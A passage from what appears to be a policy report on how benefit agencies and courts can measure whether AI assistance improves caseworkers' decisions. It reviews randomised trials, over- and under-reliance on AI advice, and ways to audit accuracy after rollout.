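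Paired trials have a serious limitation for casework because they normally use closed files. If a tool helps caseworkers ask better questions, the interview has already taken place, so nobody will answer them. A paired trial can compare the questions, but only a trial on live claims can show whether better questions lead to fewer wrong decisions.

### When the outcome is visible after only one decision

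Reinvestigation works for most benefit claims, because an investigator can check a refused claimant's wages as easily as an approved one's. But some decisions depend on what a person will do later, and a refusal can prevent the agency from finding out. An agency that makes emergency loans learns who repays, but it can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the agency counted only bad loans as errors, it could reduce its measured errors to zero by refusing everyone.

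Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a trial can avoid the problem by randomly assigning whether the official sees the AI's advice. The official still makes every decision. For example, an invented loan scheme might have 1,000 applicants in each arm.

| | Officials without advice | Officials with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and did not repay | 100 | 70 |
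| Approved, and repaid | 600 | 610 |
| Refused | 300 | 320 |

The evaluator can count the bad loans, and there are 30 fewer of them with the advice. Wrongful refusals can't be counted directly, because no one sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But because applicants were assigned at random, each arm should contain about the same number who would repay a loan. Call that number N. Without the advice, officials approved 600 of these people, so they wrongly refused N − 600. With the advice, they wrongly refused N − 610, which is 10 fewer. The evaluator doesn't need to know N, because it cancels out in the subtraction. In total, the advice prevented 40 errors per 1,000 applicants, although officials refused more people.

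The method gives the difference between the two error rates but not the rates themselves. The agency can also weight the two kinds of error differently. For example, if it considers one wrongful refusal as bad as five bad loans, it can multiply the change in wrongful refusals by five.

The comparison with AI alone is less exact, because the software never made a decision. Where it would have approved someone whom the official refused, nobody knows whether that person would have repaid. If there are 30 such people per 1,000, the software could have made anywhere from 30 fewer errors than officials on those cases to 30 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst cases, which are close together when officials and software mostly agree. An evaluator can do this for any system that can process the old cases, even one built after the trial.

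The method assumes that applicants don't know whether the official saw the advice, because knowing could change how they behave. It also assumes that advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on the next, but officials' habits can make this untrue in any trial that randomises cases.

### The court trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a court official there decides whether to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, is a simple formula that uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

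The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. A wrong decision meant either releasing someone whom the police then arrested for a new crime, or requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for one. Officials who didn't see the recommendation disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly two to ten points, but did not significantly change the error rate.

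Following the recommendation alone would have been harsher than the official's decisions and would have imposed more needless cash bail. The official's decisions were better overall if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. Below that ratio, the researchers could not tell which was better. Llama 3, an early open language model that the researchers gave the same information, was also harsher than the official. The researchers present these findings as an illustration of their method on interim data. The results cover one county, a simple score and a model that is now very old, so they can't show how a current system would do.

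*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial. Showing officials the tool's results moved their decisions in the direction it recommended. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crime, officials released 45% on a signature when they saw the results and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in hearings where officials saw the results and 27% in hearings where they did not later faced new criminal charges or arrests, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

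Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk people from low-risk people very well, and bail itself seemed to make little difference, since only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the decision. The second explanation affects what a trial should measure. When a decision hardly affects a later event, even a perfect tool can do little to improve that event, and a trial that counts only the event will find little effect. A benefit refusal directly determines whether someone gets paid, so a casework trial should count wrong decisions first and treat later events as supporting evidence.

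### Varying the AI's accuracy on purpose

A trial of one tool gives a single result, which may be out of date by the time the agency finishes procurement. Evaluators can learn more by controlling how often the advice is right. In *LLMs in social services*, a trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote the chatbot's answers in advance and set its accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%. In the eye-tracking study, researchers similarly placed the "AI" marks on X-rays by hand to give them a sensitivity and specificity of 80%.

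This makes it possible to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, which an overall error rate can't do. The evaluator needs three figures for the same set of cases. Here they are for an invented office:

| What the caseworker saw | Share of decisions that were right |
|---|---|
| No advice | 80% |
| Correct advice | 90% |
| Wrong advice | 50% |

Wrong advice costs 30 percentage points, which is the harm from over-reliance. Correct advice still leaves 10% of decisions wrong, which is the gap from under-reliance. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, the office's accuracy with it will be

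90% × a + 50% × (1 − a)

Caseworkers' accuracy with the tool equals their unaided 80% when *a*, the share of cases the tool gets right, is 75%. A worse tool lowers their accuracy, and one that is right 95% of the time raises it to 88%. Making that tool perfect would add only two points. Persuading caseworkers to accept correct advice more often, so that they were right 95% of the time when they saw it, would add almost five. The agency would do better to spend its money on encouraging this, for example by showing staff the source of each answer, than on a better model.

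The formula assumes that people react to a wrong answer in the same way however often the tool makes mistakes. Testing several accuracy levels, as in Los Angeles, checks that assumption, because staff may stop trusting the tool after a run of bad answers or accept its answers out of habit after a long run of good ones. Their beliefs about the tool can matter too. The radiologists in the eye-tracking study knew the marks' stated accuracy, and people who hear "80%" may check more than people who hear nothing.

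Planted mistakes should resemble real ones, because caseworkers will catch absurd errors and look more careful than they are. To measure the effect of bad advice, Gosciak and colleagues used only questions that language models had answered wrongly. For a summarising tool, the most realistic mistake is an omission. Evaluators should plant errors only in closed cases or test questions.

On live claims, an agency can get similar information by running the tool on every case and hiding its output in the arm without AI. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. Once reviewers have established the right answers, the evaluator can compare the two arms' error rates on only the claims where the tool was wrong. If caseworkers who saw the bad advice made more errors than those who didn't, they relied on it too much. The same comparison on claims where the tool was right shows how much of its good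 advice caseworkers used.

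## What trials with caseworkers and adjudicators have found

Five papers from 2026 report randomised trials of AI with unemployment adjudicators, food assistance advisers, reviewers of court files, child protection teams and trial judges. None of the trials counted wrong decisions on live benefit claims, which is the figure a benefit agency would most want. Three used closed files or test questions, and only the child protection trial followed what happened to the people concerned.

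### Drafts that people liked but that saved no time

The adjudicators in Colorado used AI to draft follow-up questions to workers and employers. Claims data could not leave the state's secure computers, so Magesh and colleagues chose a small open model that could run there, LLaMA-3 8B. They trained it on 46,000 examples from the work of the adjudicators whom managers considered most experienced. Eight adjudicators then wrote 788 drafts for 200 old claims in which a worker had quit, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Six quality reviewers and senior managers compared drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send.

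All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, and reviewers liked the drafts written with and without it about equally. With so few adjudicators, the margin of error on the time saving is roughly half a minute either way, so the tool may have saved or added a little time. On easy claims, it helped adjudicators confirm quickly that little was missing. On complex ones, they used the time gained for editing. Their questionnaires also grew slightly, from 3.8 questions to 4.3, which means a little more work for claimants.

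The model did better against the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the original questionnaires in 31%, but there were only 90 comparisons and the gap could be due to chance. Adjudicators who worked without AI in the trial also beat the original questionnaires.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the tool didn't help the people in the trial. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than their average colleague, since the agency did not pick them at random. The conditions were unusually good, with no backlog and all the relevant information on one screen. Or the adjudicators may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. If the first explanation is right, the tool should help new staff, and if the second is right, it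 should help in a busy office. An agency could test the first by giving the tool to trainees and the second by setting a time limit.

There is some evidence for the first. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred other people's drafts to those these two adjudicators wrote alone, but the gap disappeared when the two had the tool. If this happened across an agency, a claimant's chances would depend less on who picked up the file. But the finding comes from two people whom the researchers grouped because of a survey answer, so it justifies little more than a larger trial with inexperienced staff.

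The researchers also conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. This slightly overstates the result, because reviewers preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote alone to the model's unedited drafts. The trial also measured only the questions, since the claims were already closed.

### Finding facts in a court file

Reviewers of debt cases in Los Angeles were both faster and more accurate with AI assistance. When people don't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment in the creditor's favor. Only 6% of the people whom debt collectors sue in Los Angeles respond, so a court attorney's review is often the only check on the claim. The attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues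 (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. They found that 4% should have been denied outright, 10% should have been for a smaller amount, and 32% needed corrections before being granted.

The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search the case file, which averages about 55 pages. For each of seven requirements, it answers yes or no and quotes the supporting passage, with a link to the highlighted page. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the tool, with a limit of ten minutes per case.

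With the tool, students' average accuracy across the seven requirements rose from about 88% to 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, so errors fell by nearly half. The paper's headline figure of 6.0% is the same gain in relative terms. The students also worked 25.9% faster, which saved about a minute and a half over a whole case.

The gains were largest where a student had to search the file for one fact. Accuracy on the date of the last payment, which determines whether the creditor sued in time, rose from 78% to 88%, and the check took 34% less time. But the tool hardly improved accuracy on whether the creditor had asked for more than its original claim, because students already knew where to look. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants where people can check an answer faster than they can find it. The British asylum summary tool had no such links, so it lacked this advantage.

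Most of the average improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound cases. Among the 11 reviews of cases that should have failed outright, unaided students caught eight and students with the tool caught nine. The tool helped more in the 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for too much, raising the number caught from 11 to 17. These numbers are small, but the type of error matters because the court itself errs by being too lenient. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, it had rejected none, although the researchers found six that it should have rejected. A tool that mainly stops people from being too strict may help such a court less.

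The students were also new to this work, had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and followed a checklist that the court doesn't normally use. The reference standard was the majority view of three law student research assistants, who spent about 14 minutes on each case and agreed with each other only moderately well on some requirements. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

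### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

The Los Angeles trial with food assistance advisers gives the clearest evidence on over-reliance and under-reliance, because Gosciak and colleagues decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The participants were 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations, who help people apply for SNAP but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on common errors in SNAP cases. The 31 who saw no suggestions got 49% right, compared with the 20 to 25% expected from guessing. The other 94 saw one suggestion per question and scored 21 percentage points higher on average.

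| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Gain over the unaided 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 53–73% | 26 | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 27 points |

The 21-point average depends on the mix of suggestions the researchers chose, and more than half of the group saw nearly perfect ones. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, would have scored 76 to 82% on the same tests, between the first two rows.

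To measure the effect of bad advice, the researchers looked at 35 questions that language models had got wrong. Unaided caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points, to 20%. With the formula from the previous section, caseworkers break even on these questions when the tool is right about a third of the time:

(38 − 20) / (73 − 20) = 0.34

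So even a poor chatbot would help people with questions this hard. Easy questions are different. Caseworkers got at least 75% of them right unaided, and wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by about two-thirds, to roughly 25%. Even if every correct suggestion led to a correct answer, the tool would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time to break even:

(75 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.67

A chatbot that advisers consult only when they are stuck can therefore be much less accurate than one that appears beside every question.

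Under-reliance became the larger problem as the suggestions improved. Caseworkers' accuracy kept up with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80% accurate, then fell behind, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, with no sign that this changed with the chatbot's quality.

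The suggestions made no difference to speed. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without, even though the suggestions gave them more to read.

The conditions favored the tool. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or any other outside help, so the unaided group could not look up rules as they might at work. The tool's users didn't have to write a prompt, and experts had picked the best-written suggestions. Only 4% of participants were very familiar with the material, and 37% failed an attention check. Government eligibility workers have more training on SNAP, so they would probably gain less from correct advice and could lose more from wrong advice.

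The law students in the default judgment trial caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. One likely reason they caught most mistakes is that they could check each recommendation against a highlighted page, while the food assistance advisers had to rely on memory. The two trials differ in too many other ways to settle this, and Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

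In Colorado, adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it 1% of the time. Magesh and colleagues saw little evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance in these figures. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the originals, which shows that adjudicators were adding something. But an adjudicator can rewrite every question in a draft and still not notice that it omits an important topic. The trial did not plant such gaps, so it could not measure how often adjudicators missed them.

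### Two trials in live work

The child protection trial measured harm to children directly. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether the team could see a risk score for the family. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

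The score came from a regression model, which is much simpler than a language model. It rated each child's likelihood of removal to foster care within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. The model used past records that the workers could already look up, but not the new allegation. Workers recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by linking the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. Children whose teams had the score did better on the index by 0.05 standard deviations (confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.10). Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, but the confidence interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the drops was statistically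 significant on its own, and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the visits into an index. The trial therefore offers promising but not conclusive evidence that the score prevented harm.

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and having it did not make their discussions longer. But teams with the score seem to have chosen better. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer of the hospital visits in the index.

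Surprisingly, teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they had the score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together the family's history and let them think about what had changed. With it, they were more likely to mention siblings, custody and the timing of events. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The score may also have reduced needless investigations of Black children with low scores, but only 170 Black children took part, too few to be confident.

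The trial with Pakistani judges is the largest of the five and mainly measured output. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models with a library of about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. The 1,559 judges in the trial were about half of the country's trial judges.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
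|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | comparison group | comparison group |

Training made a large difference to judges' use of JudgeGPT. Trained judges also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to detect. In about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do something close to their own job, such as assessing which decision was right or writing the reasoning.

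Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with a typical share of trained judges, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% more than the average district. This estimate is less secure than the trial's size suggests. Court records were available only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer trained judges, and those numbers depended partly on how many judges volunteered. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the first 979 judges to enrol all received the tool and the training, and only the later 580 were randomised among the three groups.

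The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If 20% of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. The average judge decides 115 cases a month, so each would have decided around 440 extra cases a year after logging in about 60 times and sending some 200 prompts over 40 weeks. Mehmood and colleagues partly address this doubt by showing that districts with many and few trained judges had followed similar trends before 2024. Output may well have risen, but measuring by how much would require records for individual judges. The paper's estimate that JudgeGPT saved $38.50 for every dollar spent also depends on the size of that increase.

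The trial's evidence on quality is indirect. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and it will take years to learn how many succeed. The researchers also used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the trial. It rated the later judgment better in 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for judges without the tool, though the difference could still be due to chance under a stricter statistical test. Two Pakistani lawyers made the same choice as the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. These scores measure how well judges write and argue, and nobody checked whether the right side had won.

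### When speed and accuracy moved together

The five trials differ in what the AI did for people, which may explain much of the difference in their results.

| Trial | What the AI supplied | Speed | Accuracy or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default judgments | Facts from the file, with the page | 26% faster | Up 5.3 points |
| Los Angeles advisers | A likely answer | No change | Up 21 points |
| Child protection | A summary of family history as a score | No change | Probably less harm to children |
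| Colorado adjudicators | Draft questions | No change | No change on average |
| Pakistani judges | Research and help with writing | More cases resolved, by an uncertain amount | Correctness not measured |

Both time and errors clearly fell only in the default judgment trial. Searching was the slow part of that job and the part where people made mistakes, and a student could confirm a date on a highlighted page in seconds. In Colorado, the slow part was deciding what to ask. A draft didn't settle that, and adjudicators still had to check it against the claim. The advisers in Los Angeles became more accurate but no faster because the suggestions supplied knowledge they lacked.

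Average quality did not measurably fall in any of the trials. But managers in these trials did not shorten the time allowed per case or raise targets because staff had AI, so the trials show what happens when staff can spend the time AI saves on checking. The evidence on speed targets in section three suggests that accuracy could fall if an agency removes that time.

### People with AI against AI alone

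Staff who do better with AI may still do worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That is about 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points.

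In the previous section's example of a three-arm trial, Vaccaro and colleagues would record a loss because the AI alone did better than caseworkers using it, even though the tool improved the caseworkers' decisions slightly. A loss therefore does not mean that AI made people worse. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. Decision tasks in particular showed losses, while creative tasks looked more promising, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024).

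*AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find and combine new studies as they appear, also found a shortfall. By October 2026, it put the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the shortfall may not have grown. But it would tend to grow as AI improves if people keep overriding good advice.

The casework trials only partly fit this pattern. The Los Angeles advisers scored about 76% when given suggestions that were 96 to 100% accurate, far short of the better chatbots. The law students did about one percentage point better on average than the default judgment tool, but that difference could be due to chance. In Colorado, adjudicators improved on the model's drafts but did no better than when they worked without it. The child protection trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone,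 because the law didn't allow it. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers who had the score did better than the score would have done alone, which is plausible because only the workers knew about the new allegation.

Two studies gave OpenAI models materials from earlier experiments with real judges. GPT-4o made significantly fewer errors than the judges in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), and *Judge AI* (2026) also found that a model followed the law more accurately than judges had. *Judge AI* questions whether this made the model a better judge, since its strict approach resembled that of students. The judges in these experiments also had less time than usual and no clerks. More importantly for casework, the judges and models were given the facts, whereas many wrong benefit decisions begin when nobody asks for a relevant fact.

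People and AI can also work together without one seeing the other's answer first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined separate diagnoses by doctors and AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because doctors and AI made different mistakes.

An agency could try this by having a caseworker and a model decide each claim separately and sending disagreements to a second caseworker. Suppose the first caseworker is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no decisions and the model on 8%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 16.4% of cases and both be wrong on 0.8%. If the second caseworker settles 85% of the disagreements correctly, the final error rate is

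0.8% + 0.15 × 16.4% = 3.3%

In practice some cases will mislead both of them, so the true rate would be higher. The agency also saves no time on the first decision and has to pay for the second. This method is better suited to an agency that wants fewer errors than to one that wants faster decisions.

### What stronger models would change

Much of the AI in these trials was far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The Colorado model was small even by the standards of 2024, the Pakistani judges used the GPT-4 family, and the default judgment tool used a model from 2025. The child protection score did not use a language model. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the Pakistani gains are probably a minimum, since newer models write better and make fewer things up. This assumes that the estimated gain was real.

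A better model should produce better drafts, so the Colorado finding of no improvement in quality may not hold today. Adjudicators might also spend less time editing, which is where their time went. But agencies can't always use the best model available. Colorado required one that could run inside its own systems, and other agencies with sensitive files may do the same. Their staff will then have a less capable model, although the models that agencies can run themselves have also improved.

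The Los Angeles results depend less on the quality of the technology, because the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves and included a version that was always right. Caseworkers using that version still got about a third of the hard questions wrong. A more accurate model can't prevent these errors if caseworkers don't know when to trust it.

Over-reliance may become more common as errors become rarer, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. That doesn't necessarily mean more wrong decisions. On the 35 questions in Los Angeles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the errors of a tool that is wrong 15% of the time would lower overall accuracy by 2.7 points. If a newer tool were wrong only 2% of the time but people never caught its mistakes, they would lose all 38 points of their unaided accuracy on those cases, which would lower overall accuracy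 by less than 0.8 points.

However, the remaining errors may not be spread evenly. If a model consistently misreads one kind of payslip or one interpreter's phrasing, most of the mistakes will affect the same group of claimants, and caseworkers who have stopped checking are unlikely to notice.

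## Checking accuracy after rollout

Caseworkers who have stopped checking a tool won't report its mistakes, so the agency has to keep looking for them after the trial ends. The supplier may replace the model, ministers may rewrite the rules, or managers may raise the daily target. After changes like these, a tool that passed its trial can cause wrongful denials while still saving as much time.

### A routine for every quarter

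The basic check is to review a random sample of finished decisions. Managers responsible for output shouldn't choose or score the cases, because they benefit from a low error rate, as did the state SNAP agencies that hid their own errors. An audit or statistics team can do both instead. Software should pick the cases only after the decisions are final, so that nobody can take special care over them.

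Suppose an agency makes 50,000 decisions a quarter and checks 600 of them. If the error rate is about 10%, that check would reveal a jump to 15% but could easily miss a rise to 12%, so the agency should also report the combined error rate for the last four quarters.

If 2,000 of the 50,000 claimants needed an interpreter, the sample would include only about 24 of them. The agency can check more of them and then weight the results, as tax agencies can with targeted audits.

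| | Decisions | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with an interpreter | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All others | 48,000 | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| Whole agency, weighted | 50,000 | 600 | | 9.4% |

The weighted error rate is 4% of 20% plus 96% of 9%, or about 9.4%. The unweighted rate, 76 errors in 600 cases, is 12.7%, which overstates the problem. The extra checks widen the margin of error for the whole agency only slightly, from 2.3 points to 2.7. The same method suits any group in which a wrong decision does unusual harm, such as refused asylum seekers who could soon be deported.

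The agency should also keep a small group of claims without AI, if it can. Randomly assigning 5% of claims to this group would give 2,500 a quarter, more than enough to sample. But caseworkers who use the tool on the other 95% may get out of practice at deciding claims without it, which would make the tool look better than it is. If the tool helps, claimants in the group without AI get worse decisions, so the agency should decide in advance what result would end the comparison.

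The agency needs to recheck accuracy whenever the model or policy changes. Before switching models, it can run the old and new versions on the same closed files, for which reviewers have already determined the right answers. Suppose that on 500 files the new version corrects 10 of the old one's mistakes and makes 15 new ones. The error rate rises by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about two points, so the new version may not be worse overall. But if 12 of the 15 new mistakes involve the same kind of payslip, the agency has found a fault it can fix before launch.

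This test covers the model alone, so the agency should also check more live decisions in the first weeks after the switch. When the rules change, reviewers have to work out the answers to the old files again. Contracts should require suppliers to announce updates, since otherwise the agency may not know there is anything to check.

### Why people miss rare errors

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this with radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. Cancer still appeared in only about 1% of all scans, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted scan. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same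 100 scans in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The average shift in how much evidence they demanded was large but probably overstated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

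These studies are about searching images, and reading a case file may be different. If the same thing happens in casework, a caseworker who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 AI summaries will need a stronger hint to doubt the next one, and so will a quality reviewer who passes nearly everything.

### Planting cases with known answers

Because real threats are rare, airports test screeners with artificial ones. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener then learns that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require such systems. At many airports, EU rules require retraining for screeners who catch too few of the images. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of them.

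Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system. They also tested planted targets in laboratory searches for rare letters among similar ones. In an experiment with 81 people, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 69% to 74%.

The benefit was mainly in finding the letter that the researchers planted most often, which people found 79% of the time instead of 71%. The gain for the other letter was three points, which could be due to chance. An agency that plants only wrong dates may therefore teach its caseworkers to check dates and little else. Planted cases should include every kind of mistake the tool is known to make, especially omissions.

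Unrealistic tests are another problem, because screeners who learn to spot fake images will score well without getting better at finding real threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags.

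Planted cases can also make people too suspicious. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used a simulated screening task to compare having two people read each image with having one person read it and spending the time saved on planted targets. The planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more false ones, with no convincing improvement in telling them apart. Only 14 people did the first readings, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. In casework, a false alarm may mean asking for more payslips from someone who has already sent enough, so an agency should count unnecessary requests as well as the errors that caseworkers catch.

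To plant a case, an agency could copy a closed claim, change the names, and remove a deciding fact from the AI summary while leaving it in the transcript. The claim would then go into a caseworker's ordinary queue, and the system would block the decision letter and explain the test afterwards. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and caseworkers should likewise know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

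If caseworkers together receive 200 planted cases a month and catch 70% of the mistakes, the margin of error is about six percentage points. For one caseworker who receives 24 planted cases in a year, it is about 18 points, which is too wide for a fair appraisal.

### Combining an AI reviewer with a human sample

An AI reviewer could read all 50,000 decisions and flag the ones that look wrong, but its count will be inaccurate if it misses errors or flags sound decisions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct such a count using a small sample that people have checked. The method is closely related to the regression formula USDA uses for SNAP.

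Suppose the AI flags 8% of the 50,000 decisions. People check a random 600, of which the AI had flagged 7.5%, and find 10% wrong. The AI's count was 2.5 points too low in the sample, so the agency adds 2.5 points to the count for all decisions:

corrected error rate = 8% + (10% − 7.5%) = 10.5%

The margin depends on how often the AI and the people disagree about individual cases. Suppose the 600 cases divide like this:

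| | People: wrong | People: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 39 | 6 | 45 |
| AI passes it | 21 | 534 | 555 |
| Total | 60 | 540 | 600 |

They disagree on 27 cases, or 4.5%. For yes-or-no findings like these, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √((0.045 − 0.025²) / 600 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 50,000) = 0.017

or 1.7 points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 8.8% and 12.2%. The human sample alone would have given 10%, plus or minus 2.4 points. To match the combined estimate without the AI, people would have had to check about 1,190 decisions. An agency that relied only on the AI's flags would have reported 8%, plus or minus 0.2 points, which is precise but wrong.

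The flags also help the agency correct individual decisions. At the sample's rates, about 3,500 of the 4,000 flagged decisions would be wrong, and staff could reopen them. About 1,750 more wrong decisions would remain among those the AI passed.

With a poor AI reviewer, the method can be worse than ignoring the AI. If the reviewer still flagged 45 of the 600 cases but only 21 of those were wrong, the margin would grow to 2.6 points. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that gives the AI's flags less weight when they are less accurate. Here it would give them about 40% weight and reduce the margin to 2.3 points, slightly better than the human sample alone.

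The correction also depends on the human sample being random and current. If people checked the 600 cases before a rule changed, the 2.5-point correction describes mistakes under the old rule. The agency also must not use the same 600 cases to improve the AI reviewer's instructions, because the reviewer would look more accurate on those cases than on the other decisions.

The AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the assistant whose work it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given it too.

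AI reviewers from different suppliers can still miss many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and stronger correlations among the most accurate ones, even those from different providers. If two AI reviewers each miss 35% of errors, both will miss the same error about 12% of the time if their misses are unrelated, and about 17% of the time if the correlation is 0.21. Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built in another way.

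Shared mistakes don't bias the corrected estimate as long as people check their sample independently, because the cases the AI wrongly passed then appear in the table. The method fails if the human checkers also rely on the assistant's summaries. Suppose the summary left out the deciding fact in 20 of the 60 wrong decisions, and the AI reviewer passed all 20. Checkers who read only the summary would find the other 40 errors, or 6.7%, and the corrected estimate would fall from 10.5% to about 7.2%.

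### Insight, a tool for checking quality

The US Social Security Administration has used software to check the quality of decisions since 2017. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called Insight, which combines the text of a disability decision with data on the claimant and alerts staff to about 30 kinds of possible problem. For example, it can compare an age-related rule cited in the decision with the claimant's date of birth. It doesn't recommend an outcome. Staff who draft decisions for judges can run it before a decision goes out, and staff who handle appeals use it to look for faults in decisions already made.

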